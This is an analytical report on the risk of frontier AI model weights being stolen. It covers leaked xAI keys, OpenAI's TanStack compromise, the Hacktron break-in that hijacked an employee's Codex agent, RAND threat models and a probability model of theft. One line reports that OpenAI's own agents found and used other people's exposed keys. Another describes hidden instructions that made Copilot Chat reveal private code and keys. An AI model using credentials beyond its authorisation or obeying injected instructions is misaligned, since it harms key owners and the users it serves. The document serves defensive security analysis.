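Two API keys for the models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, leaked on GitHub in 2025. The first stayed there for about two months and gave access to private and unreleased models (Krebs on Security, 2025). Strangers try AWS keys leaked on GitHub within minutes, but that doesn't show that anyone tried this one. Criminals use programs to search for keys they can turn into money, and those programs may not have been looking for xAI keys.

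The second key leaked on 13 July 2025, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency committed a script containing it, called agent.py. BeyondMachines' *DOGE Employee exposes AI API Keys in source code* reports that the key gave access to more than four dozen xAI models. When Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* appeared, xAI had made no statement and had reportedly not revoked the key. A scan of xAI's own repositories would not have caught the leak, because it came from a government employee.

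An API key normally only lets its holder use a model, so neither leak was a step towards stealing the weights unless the keys had permissions that nobody has reported. A competitor with the first key could still have tested an unreleased model before its launch, or collected its answers to train another model. Collecting enough answers for training takes many requests, so a tight spending limit on the key would have made it impractical.

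Likewise, the private online group that gained access to Claude Mythos could run the restricted model but apparently did not have its files.

### Stolen credentials and signing certificates at OpenAI

In May 2026 the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign reached OpenAI through an infected version of TanStack, a common open-source library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the malware ran on two employees' devices, got into internal source code repositories that those employees could open, and copied "limited credential material" from them. OpenAI did not say how much the malware copied or what the credentials gave access to.

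OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended users' login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside firm to investigate. The company says it has confirmed that the attackers took no other information or code from the repositories. It says only that its analysis had not identified any later misuse of the credentials or further access by the attackers. This is harder to rule out, because investigators can easily miss the misuse of a valid credential.

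The affected repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Operating systems check the signature to see who made a program, so a thief with the certificates could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI reported no sign of that. As a precaution, it replaced its certificates and told everyone using its Mac apps to update.

OpenAI replaced the ordinary credentials at once but planned to revoke the old Mac certificate only on 12 June, 30 days after the announcement. Immediate revocation might have caused Macs to block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine apps. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with its platform partners to stop new software signed with the old certificate from passing notarisation, a check that Mac software normally needs. Macs would then block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. The delay shows why companies are slow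 to revoke some secrets even when they know about a leak. Revocation can disrupt everything that relies on the secret, which here included every copy of the Mac apps.

After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had already begun introducing settings that block recently published package versions, which gives others time to notice if a new version is malicious. The phased rollout hadn't reached the two devices. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

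OpenAI found no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property, so there is no reason to think the attackers got close to the weights. But an attacker specifically seeking OpenAI's weights would have had the same access to two staff devices, and could have used it more patiently.

### A break-in without a leaked secret

Two months later, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code in less than three days, without using a publicly leaked secret. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes the two flaws they chained together, one in the software that runs OpenAI's public help forum and one in OpenAI's login system.

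1. On 23 July 2026 the researchers began to examine how the forum software handled uploaded images, and found a flaw there. Anthropic's Claude models helped them find it and write the code to exploit it.
2. On the morning of 25 July they used the flaw to take control of the forum's server.
3. People log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the server held tokens for its users. These should have been of no use elsewhere, but because of the flaw in the login system they also worked on ChatGPT. Some of them belonged to OpenAI employees.
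4. Some of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository, and then stopped.

In Verizon's terms, this break-in began with an exploited software flaw and spread with stolen credentials. Limiting the tokens to the forum would have stopped it, but leak prevention would not have, since nobody had leaked them.

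The three accounts agree that the researchers read little, but differ on how much. The researchers write that they chose the proposed change as proof so that they wouldn't learn anything sensitive. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says they also read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the contents might be sensitive. OpenAI says its review of GitHub showed only "limited" reading of information about its private repositories and of code changes.

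People familiar with the repository told the Journal that it holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, which make its models faster and more efficient, but not the weights. An intruder with one employee's account could therefore have reached training methods, some of which are small enough that they could be learned from even limited reading.

The repository may also have contained secrets that give access to other systems. The researchers' proposed change was number 1,186,742, and GitHub numbers proposed changes and reported issues in a single sequence, so the repository had seen roughly 1.2 million of the two combined. If each of these were a single-commit change, secrets leaked at the public rate of 1.48 per 100 commits, and nobody had removed any, the history would hold more than 17,000 secrets. OpenAI surely blocks secrets better than the average GitHub user does, but even 1% of that number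 would be about 175, and an intruder looking for the weights would need only one that opened the right system.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers first reported the problem. That is quick, but the response began only because the researchers reported their own break-in. They had control of the forum by about 6:00 UTC on 25 July, almost 17 hours before the fix. At one gigabit per second, a thief could have copied Kimi K3's weights more than four times in that period, so lack of time did not protect OpenAI's weights. They were safe either because the accounts the researchers took over didn't give access to them, or because the researchers stopped before finding out whether any did. Public reports don't show which.

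The case also bears on how many people could carry out a similar attack. The researchers had tried a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic makes available to vetted security professionals, but it failed to produce a working attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and the new model succeeded the next day. Hacktron's chief technology officer told the Journal that the team were three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex. This understates the expertise of a professional security team, but they did not need a state's resources.

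The Hacker News notes that OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw in its login system. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for finding it. The company added that its reward programme excluded tests of the forum, so the payment covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side.

### AI assistants that hold their users' access

Codex mattered in the Hacktron case because it could already open the employee's code. People connect such assistants to GitHub, Slack and email so the assistants can work for them, and whoever takes over an assistant gets the same access. The researchers, rootxharsh and colleagues, stopped at GitHub but believe they could have reached many other connected services.

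Criminals have gone after the same kind of token. In June 2026 The Hacker News reported on codexui-android, an npm package that lets people use Codex through a web page. It worked as advertised and had more than 29,000 downloads a week, but for about a month it had also been sending its users' Codex login tokens to a server the attacker controlled. The victims were OpenAI's customers, and the obvious risk to them is that the attacker uses the model on their paid accounts. But an AI company's engineers use coding agents too, and the Hacktron case shows that an account of this kind can give access to much more than a chatbot.

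A month earlier, criminals had copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and posted their own version on Hugging Face. It installed an infostealer on Windows computers and reached the top of the site's trending list, with 244,000 downloads. Anyone can inflate a download count with a program, so there may have been far fewer victims. AI researchers are among the people most likely to try a new model on the day it appears, and their saved passwords would be more useful than most to someone trying to steal model weights.

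AI agents can also pick up leaked secrets. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had found and used exposed keys belonging to other people.

### Conversations as a way in

An intruder can learn about training methods without accessing the code. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to two people familiar with the incident cited in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star.

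Staff discussions can reveal which ideas worked and which failed, and they take far less effort to read than a large codebase. They can also contain credentials, as GitGuardian's figures for chat tools suggest. It is unknown whether the messages the hacker saw at OpenAI included any.

In the most recent case, police arrested a former OpenAI employee in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in the company's San Francisco offices to capture sensitive conversations. The alleged conduct involved no computer break-in. The Hacker News reports that a judge agreed in November to release the former employee on a $1 million bond. No court has yet convicted anyone. A hidden microphone would pick up talk about training methods and perhaps a password read aloud, but it could not copy terabytes of weights.

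### Losses case by case

The table sorts the cases by the four kinds of loss. "Exposed" means someone with the leaked secret could have taken the material, whether or not anyone did. A dash means the accounts report no loss of that kind.

| Case | Paid or restricted use of models | Source code | Training methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messaging systems, 2023 | – | – | Some details taken | – |
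| xAI key, first leak, 2025 | Exposed, including unreleased models | – | – | – |
| xAI key, July 2025 | Exposed, more than four dozen models | – | – | – |
| Unnamed company in Wiz's scan, 2025 | – | – | Training data exposed | Apparently exposed, about 1,000 private models |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Used without permission | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026 | – | Credentials taken from repositories | – | – |
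| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Staff accounts taken over | Reached, limited reading | Exposed | Not in the repository |

The table can't give a leakage rate, because these cases became public for different reasons and nobody knows how many others there were. It does show that what was lost depended largely on the kind of secret involved. The API keys for xAI's models only allowed people to use those models. Staff accounts gave access to code and messages. The only secret that seems to have exposed private weights was a credential for the service where the company stored them.

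### What the lack of known thefts is worth

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 cases in the table is one. This is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have become public.

OpenAI's three incidents became public in different ways. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it from the press in July 2024, more than a year later. The company announced the TanStack theft itself, though it could hardly have kept the theft quiet, because everyone with its Mac apps had to install an update. The Hacktron break-in became public after 50 days, when the researchers published their own account. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed other previously unreported security incidents and a new disclosure policy, according to 张. OpenAI's president, Greg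 Brockman, said a security review had found several serious problems, which the company had fixed.

A theft of model weights would be unlikely to become public in any of these ways. Customers wouldn't need to update anything, and a thief who wanted to run the model quietly would have no reason to publish an account. The company might not know about the theft either, since even the spies Mandiant caught had typically gone unnoticed for months. Outsiders who know of a leak may also withhold the victim's name, as Wiz did with the company whose token gave access to 1,000 private models.

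A short calculation shows how much the silence should change anyone's mind. Let p be the chance, before looking at the news, that someone has stolen a frontier developer's private weights, and let d be the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If no theft is public, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that one happened:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

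| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Chance that one happened, given that none is public |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The lack of reported thefts is very reassuring if nearly every theft becomes public, but it should barely change an initial estimate of 20% if most thefts stay hidden.

The value of d depends on the thief. An amateur would probably boast or post the files online, and an extortionist has to contact the company and threaten to publish. For thieves like these, d is fairly high, so the lack of known cases is decent evidence that they haven't succeeded. A government that stole weights for its own use would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim might too. In that case d could easily be 10% or less, and the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

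## Expert threat models of weight theft

The public record can't show how likely a state is to steal model weights, so security specialists rely on threat models, which are structured judgements about who might attack, how, and how likely they are to succeed. Most public discussion of weight theft uses the threat model in *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

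### How RAND graded attackers and defences

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were national security officials, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and written sources, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could directly help someone reach and copy the weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

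The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, access to isolated networks or stray signals, physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence such as bribery. A military takeover is the least likely method on the list.

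RAND sorted attackers into five grades, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and defined a security level to match each.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
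| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than crime syndicates, but they already have access. RAND put both in the same category because stopping either takes a similar investment.

Each level has a list of defences. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the weight store. At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so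 would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts also scored how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they disagreed with. Many gave ranges or comments instead of single scores, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

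RAND ignored opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a certain kind of attacker couldn't do something it had already done. This is sensible, though a known case can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible but not a claim that it is easy, so the rule probably raised some scores and lowered none.

### Stolen credentials in RAND's model

RAND's category for compromised credentials contains four methods. The first is social engineering, which means tricking people, for example with a fake login page. The second is password cracking, which means using a program to guess passwords. The third is using credentials that someone has left exposed. The fourth is expanding access, in which an intruder already inside finds credentials that open more systems. The table gives RAND's scores as chances of success.

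| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Password cracking | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Expanding access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Of the 38 attack methods, exposed credentials most closely match the leaks that scanners count. They are also among the best options for an amateur (OC1), for whom only social engineering and attacks on out-of-date software score as high.

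The experts scored amateurs higher at using exposed credentials than at expanding their access, and scored crime syndicates higher at expanding. They apparently thought that weak attackers can often log in somewhere but struggle to get further. An organised group is almost certain to get further after its first login, so that login matters more.

RAND's cases show how ordinary the starting points can be:

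- Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after exposing keys or passwords in public GitHub repositories.
- A misconfigured server at Verkada exposed credentials for internal systems in 2021, which gave access to customers' private data.
- An attacker got into Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had suffered its own breach.
- An intruder at LastPass, which stores other people's passwords, exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password.
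- The thieves who robbed the retailer Target of customer data first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor.

The experts also warned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people bypass normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Even at a company with several layers of protection, a few administrators or lawyers may have access to every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because some of these staff have little technical training. A thief with the right lawyer's login could bypass most of the company's defences.

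### What the percentages mean

Each score is an expert's rounded opinion, not a measured rate, about one attacker trying one method against one target. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, so the scores don't describe a frontier developer with better security.

RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Control of a random device with no useful permissions didn't count. Under this definition, amateurs can have a 40–60% chance of success with exposed credentials against a company at SL1, even though SL1 is supposed to stop most amateurs. Most of them would presumably fail at a later step.

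Multiplying the scores would not give the chance of a complete theft, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks the method depends on. The product would count some difficulties twice.

RAND's evidence on exposed credentials includes a public leak rate of 5.5 in every 1,000 GitHub commits. RAND's score for that attack method and the published scans therefore rest partly on the same kind of data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent findings would be.

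The experts mostly agreed about digital methods and weaker attackers, so the left-hand side of the credentials table is among the less disputed parts of the model. They disagreed much more about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The scores are also from 2024, before AI became much better at finding software flaws, so some of RAND's scores for the weaker grades are probably too low now. RAND gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Thiergart noted in her May 2025 talk that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in Linux, and by July 2026 the three Hacktron researchers were using Claude to write a working attack. Hacktron's team were professionals, but the same tools are available to amateurs.

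### Extending the model to training methods

RAND's later report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, applies the same approach to training methods, which they call algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Most of the new ones exploit the fact that people can see, hear or remember an idea, and they include watching a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation and learning from a former employee. They say they carried over the other 38, but they also changed the old list. Password cracking, for example, no longer has its own entry.

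Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged whether each method was feasible for each grade of attacker, and the authors converted the yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. A high score seems to mean that most experts said yes, so the scores aren't comparable with the probabilities in the 2024 report.

The experts rated exposed credentials as feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. They said the same of misconfigured systems, social engineering, former employees and attacks through open-source software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to human and process failures at the victim, since none of these methods needs much technical skill. They assume that one stolen login may give access to several places where valuable methods are stored, such as code, documents and chat.

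Experts also describe a route that barely existed in 2024. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal parts of it to an employee who has no permission to see them. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and Amazon keys from private repositories.

The main defence they recommend is to divide the information so that nobody can see all of it. At their fourth level, encryption separates the compartments. This separation is meant to stop a planted employee, but it should also limit a thief who has taken over an honest employee's account.

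### A design that expects credentials to fail

The most demanding published design is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of engineers and security specialists that Thiergart co-leads. It assumes an OC5 attacker and a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised hardware and staff vetting. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

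The standard says little directly about passwords and API keys. Its section on identification and authentication covers only AI chips, which have to prove their identity to one another with keys built into the hardware. For ordinary logins, Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to follow existing high-security government standards. The design nevertheless makes a stolen credential much less useful, in three ways:

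1. The network that holds the weights has no connection to the outside world. Someone with a valid password in another country has nowhere to type it.
2. Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them with the highest clearance. One stolen identity isn't enough.
3. A physical limit on outgoing data surrounds each "weight enclave", the innermost area where the weights are in use. The authors intend it to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail".

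The third measure, a limit on transfer speed, works no matter whose credentials the thief holds. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take more than 140 days.

Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The isolated network is for development and internal use. A company that sells access to the same model would need copies on servers that customers can reach, and the standard's isolation wouldn't protect those copies. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer at SL5 could keep serving a model at all.

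### Estimates of where developers stand

No frontier developer publishes an independent audit of its security level on RAND's scale, so the public has to rely on outsiders' estimates and anonymous sources.

| Source | Estimated level of leading developers |
|---|---|
| Ladish, 2024 | Most at SL2 to SL3 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, some far lower |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | Broadly equivalent to SL3 |
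| Financial Times, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |

The first estimate comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which also says that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reaches its estimate despite counting several recent security lapses at AI companies. The newest figure comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a summary of the Financial Times report. It cites security reviews and two people familiar with the matter.

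The estimates are similar, but the people who made them may have talked to the same insiders or read each other's work. They also rate each company with a single number, although a company can protect different things to different standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

The Hacktron break-in took three professionals less than three days, well within the means of an OC3 attacker. That is evidence against SL3 protection for OpenAI's code, though one success doesn't disprove a claim that a system "likely" stops such attackers. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which the researchers didn't reach.

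If the estimates are right, leading developers can stop most criminals from stealing their weights, but not a determined state. Commentators still disagree about how much ordinary credential leaks add to the danger.

### Are AI developers just fast-growing software firms?

Some critics think AI companies are no more secure than other technology firms, or even less secure. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI labs were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who run other people's attack tools. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that security startups have broken into frontier labs within hours, so a state could easily steal their secrets. If developers' security is ordinary, leak rates from ordinary companies are the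 natural ones to apply to them, though neither passage is about leak rates.

The evidence supports this for staff accounts, code and outside services. Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the private AI companies it could check, and the infected TanStack package got onto OpenAI employees' machines much as it would have at any software firm. Harjas's main example is the Hacktron break-in, where most of the work went into preparing the attack. The researchers reported the problem only about three hours after taking over the forum server.

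The evidence is much weaker for the weights. Aschenbrenner's description would put developers at about SL1, but every estimate in the table above is higher. If a company has SL3 protection, a thief with one engineer's login still needs a second person's approval and has to get past software that resists copying. How much these controls lower the thief's chance of success is unknown, because RAND published scores only for a target at SL1.

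The relevance of general credential leak rates to weight theft could depend largely on how many people have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A thief could steal the credentials of anyone with access. The general leak rate among a company's engineers is a reasonable guide to the risk if thousands of people have access, but a poor one if only 20 do.

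### Would a state bother with leaked keys?

Other specialists worry mainly about governments. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, say that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Thiergart and colleagues likewise design for an attacker with up to $1 billion and access built up over decades. Such an attacker could use unknown software flaws, bribe staff or plant an employee, but neither group concludes that leaked keys hardly matter, and the SL5 standard explicitly keeps the ordinary controls.

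RAND's scores partly support the conclusion. They give an OC5 attacker more than an 80% chance of success with each of those methods against an average technology company, so closing off leaked keys would leave such an attacker with many other ways in.

The usual reply is that capable states also take the easiest way in. RAND's appendix gives many examples. It doesn't name the attackers, but US officials have publicly blamed a foreign government in each case.

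| Operation | Government that US officials blame | How the attackers used credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Sands casino company | Iran | Took a senior engineer's credentials from a poorly protected test server |
| Sony, 2014 | North Korea | Used a worm that guessed passwords |
| US Office of Personnel Management | China | Probably obtained legitimate credentials by deception |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Russia | Sent targeted phishing messages, then harvested more credentials inside |
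| Democratic National Committee | Russia | Broke in several times through targeted phishing |
| NotPetya | Russia | Copied passwords from computers' memory to spread to more machines |
| SolarWinds | Russia | Got past multifactor logins and forged access tokens |

RAND also cites Google Cloud's finding that state actors consistently exploit weak passwords. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, too many to build a special tool for each. Using a secret technique also risks revealing it, so an intelligence agency has good reason to try a stolen password first.

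These cases show that states rely heavily on credentials, but not that they collect leaked ones. In each operation the attackers stole, guessed or forged the credentials themselves. RAND doesn't mention a state in its examples of publicly exposed credentials, such as those at Toyota and Verkada. A state would still probably use a leaked key, because searching GitHub takes almost no effort and a valid login attracts less attention than an exploit.

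Public cases also probably overstate how often states use simple methods. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and operations that use rare tools are probably harder to detect.

A leaked key therefore helps some attackers more than others. A top-priority state operation could probably get in without it, so the key would mainly save time and let the operation avoid exposing its better tools. A crime syndicate has fewer alternatives and might not get in at all without the key. If leading developers are at or just below SL3, they can only just keep criminals out.

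### Will code and methods be stolen before weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider training methods far harder to contain than weights because the methods are spread over so many people and systems, and Thiergart calls them "a much harder payload to secure". Aschenbrenner adds that a thief could steal the techniques for building a future, far more capable model years before its weights exist, because researchers are already working them out.

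The public cases mostly fit the experts' threat models. In both the 2023 messaging break-in and the Hacktron break-in, outsiders reached OpenAI's methods or code but not its weights. Thiergart also cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. That theft needed no leaked credential, which is typical of the threats that worried the experts most. They ranked human intelligence above every other category of threat to training methods.

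Weights have sometimes leaked before methods, though. In RAND's two examples, from Meta and Mistral, the weights leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders. The Hugging Face token in Wiz's scan is a similar case, because the company kept its models with an outside service. A developer that spreads copies of its weights loses the advantage that makes them easier to protect than methods.

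Public cases aren't enough to determine whether weights or methods are stolen more often, because the theft of a method leaves little evidence. If a rival starts using the same technique, it may have stolen the idea, hired someone who knew it or discovered it independently. Thefts of methods are therefore probably even more undercounted than thefts of weights.

Stealing code can also make it easier to steal weights later, because the code may contain a login that leads towards them. This risk lasts until every useful secret in the stolen copy stops working. Strict separation between the code and the weight store would prevent it.

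## From leak rates to the chance that weights are stolen

Nobody has published the share of leaked secrets that lead to an account able to read a frontier model's weights. A calculation can't supply that share, but it can show how much the estimated chance of theft depends on it and how much on the published leak rates.

### The path as a product

Expected thefts a year = N × v × l × u × a × c

N is the number of secrets a company leaks in a year, in private places as well as public ones. The other letters are shares, each taken from whatever is left after the one before:

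- v is the share that outsiders can see.
- l is the share of those that are live.
- u is the share of live ones that somebody uses before revocation.
- a, the access share, is the share of used secrets that lead to an identity able to read the weights.
- c is the share of copying attempts that succeed.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, model AI risk the same way, multiplying how often a chain of events starts by the chance that it runs to the end, and then by the harm. The formula above stops at the theft and leaves out the harm.

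The table applies the formula to an invented lab.

| Factor | Invented lab | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets leaked (N) | 500,000 commits × 1.5 per 100 = 7,500 | Invented number of commits, leak rate for public GitHub |
| Visible to outsiders (v) | 1% | Guess |
| Live (l) | 10% | Scans and stolen data gave 9% to 15% |
| Used before revocation (u) | 50% | Tests with planted AWS keys gave 9% to 82%, depending on the site |
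| Lead to the weights (a) | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 50 | Guess |
| Copying succeeds (c) | Left out at first | Guess |

Of the 7,500 secrets, outsiders can see 75. Of these, 7.5 are live, and strangers use 3.75 a year while they still work. If 1 in 1,000 of the used secrets leads to the weights, the average is 0.00375 thefts a year, which is a yearly chance of about 0.4%. If 1 in 50 leads to the weights, the average is 0.075 and the chance is about 7%.

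The thief then still has to copy the files. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing each day, so the thief's chance of success falls the longer the copying takes. If the daily chance of being noticed were 5%, a thief who needed ten days would succeed 60% of the time, and one who needed thirty days 21% of the time. The 7% would fall to about 4% for ten days of copying, or 1.6% for thirty.

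### How good are the inputs?

The number of commits is hypothetical but not unrealistically high. OpenAI's main internal repository had accumulated about 1.2 million proposed changes and issues by July 2026.

The visible share is much less certain, and the little evidence about it conflicts. Of the problems GitGuardian found with its customers' secrets, 17% were secrets leaked inside the company and 5.2% were secrets leaked in public, which would put the visible share at 23%. The invented lab would then leak about 175 live secrets a year where strangers could find them. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's scan, which covered years of history and found no verified leak at about a third of the AI companies it checked. If leaks fell on those companies at random, they would average about one verified leak each. The invented lab is much bigger than most of them, so 7.5 visible leaks a year seems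 reasonable, though several times more or fewer would too.

Multiplying the live share by the used share counts revocation twice and makes the result too low. When an owner revokes a leaked key, a scanner that tests it months later finds that it no longer works, and strangers also have less time to use it. If 30% of the visible secrets worked on the day they leaked, the expected number of thefts would triple. The tests with planted keys make the result too high, because they used AWS keys, which criminals want more than most others.

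Murray and colleagues give each factor a range instead of a single value and combine the ranges by simulation. For a simple product, a pencil is enough. Suppose that 90% of the time the leak rate is within a factor of 3 of the value in the table, the visible share within a factor of 10, and the live and used shares each within a factor of 2. Put the access share at 1 in 200, between the two guesses, and let it too be wrong by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

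10^√(Σ (log₁₀ fᵢ)²) ≈ 36

where fᵢ is the factor for each input. The middle estimate is a 1.9% yearly chance that a thief reaches the weights, and the range runs from about 0.05% to about 49%.

A range that wide is nearly useless as a forecast, but it shows which facts are worth finding out. Learning the lab's leak rate exactly would narrow the range only from a factor of 36 to a factor of 30. Learning either the access share or the visible share exactly would narrow it to a factor of 15.

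### What a company can change

Halving any factor halves the expected number of thefts, but some factors are much easier to move than others.

A company can lower its leak rate by blocking commits that contain secrets, but this stops only the secrets its scanner recognises. In the 2023 comparison of scanners, Gitleaks found 88% of the distinct secrets and GitHub's scanner found 36%. At those rates, blocking would at best cut leaks about eightfold with Gitleaks and by little more than a third with GitHub's scanner. Training may achieve less, since Meli and colleagues found that experienced developers leaked secrets too.

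The access share can change by orders of magnitude. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI development scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that about 1,000 staff at a leading US developer can work with the weights. If leaked staff credentials are spread evenly over the workforce, cutting that number to 20, the kind of cut some of RAND's experts wanted, lowers the access share fiftyfold. That is more than the twentyfold gap between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000. The company would also have to prune the accounts its programs use, or those would become the easier way in.

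Such a cut would hinder researchers, who need the weights to do their work. Hashim's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* cites Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said that protection against nation states would take "extreme" measures that looked incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed.

### When a worm arrives

The formula spreads leaks evenly over the year, but a worm can take a year's worth in an afternoon. In the Shai-Hulud 2 outbreak, each infected machine held about 0.54 live secrets on average. If a similar worm infected 50 of the invented lab's machines, it would collect about 27, compared with 7.5 visible live secrets in an ordinary year. If attackers used half of the 27 in time, the chance that at least one led to the weights would be about 1.3% if each used secret had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, and 24% if each had a 1 in 50 chance.

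Most of the infected machines in that outbreak were CI runners. If the lab's runners publish or load models, their secrets are more likely than a random developer's key to lead to the weights. But a worm also attracts attention. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI replaced every credential in the affected repositories, which a company is unlikely to do over one forgotten key that nobody has reported.

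Bursts make most years safer than the average suggests and a few years much more dangerous, even though the long-run average doesn't change if the yearly number of leaks stays the same. A company that plans for the average will therefore have too few people to revoke keys during a burst.

### An attacker who wants the weights

Most of the hypothetical lab's 3.75 used secrets go to opportunistic thieves. A criminal who wants to mine cryptocurrency might have a key that leads towards the weights and never notice. The access share therefore depends on the thief's aims as well as the key's permissions, and it should be higher for a thief who is looking for the weights.

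Suppose such an attacker has taken over one engineer's account, which can read much of the company's private code and chat. The attacker now sees 30% of the year's leaked secrets instead of 1%, and the other assumptions stay the same. That is 2,250 secrets, of which 225 are live and about 112 still work when the attacker gets to them.

| Share of used secrets that lead to the weights | Strangers searching public places | Attacker with an engineer's account |
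|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 1 in 50 | 7% | 89% |

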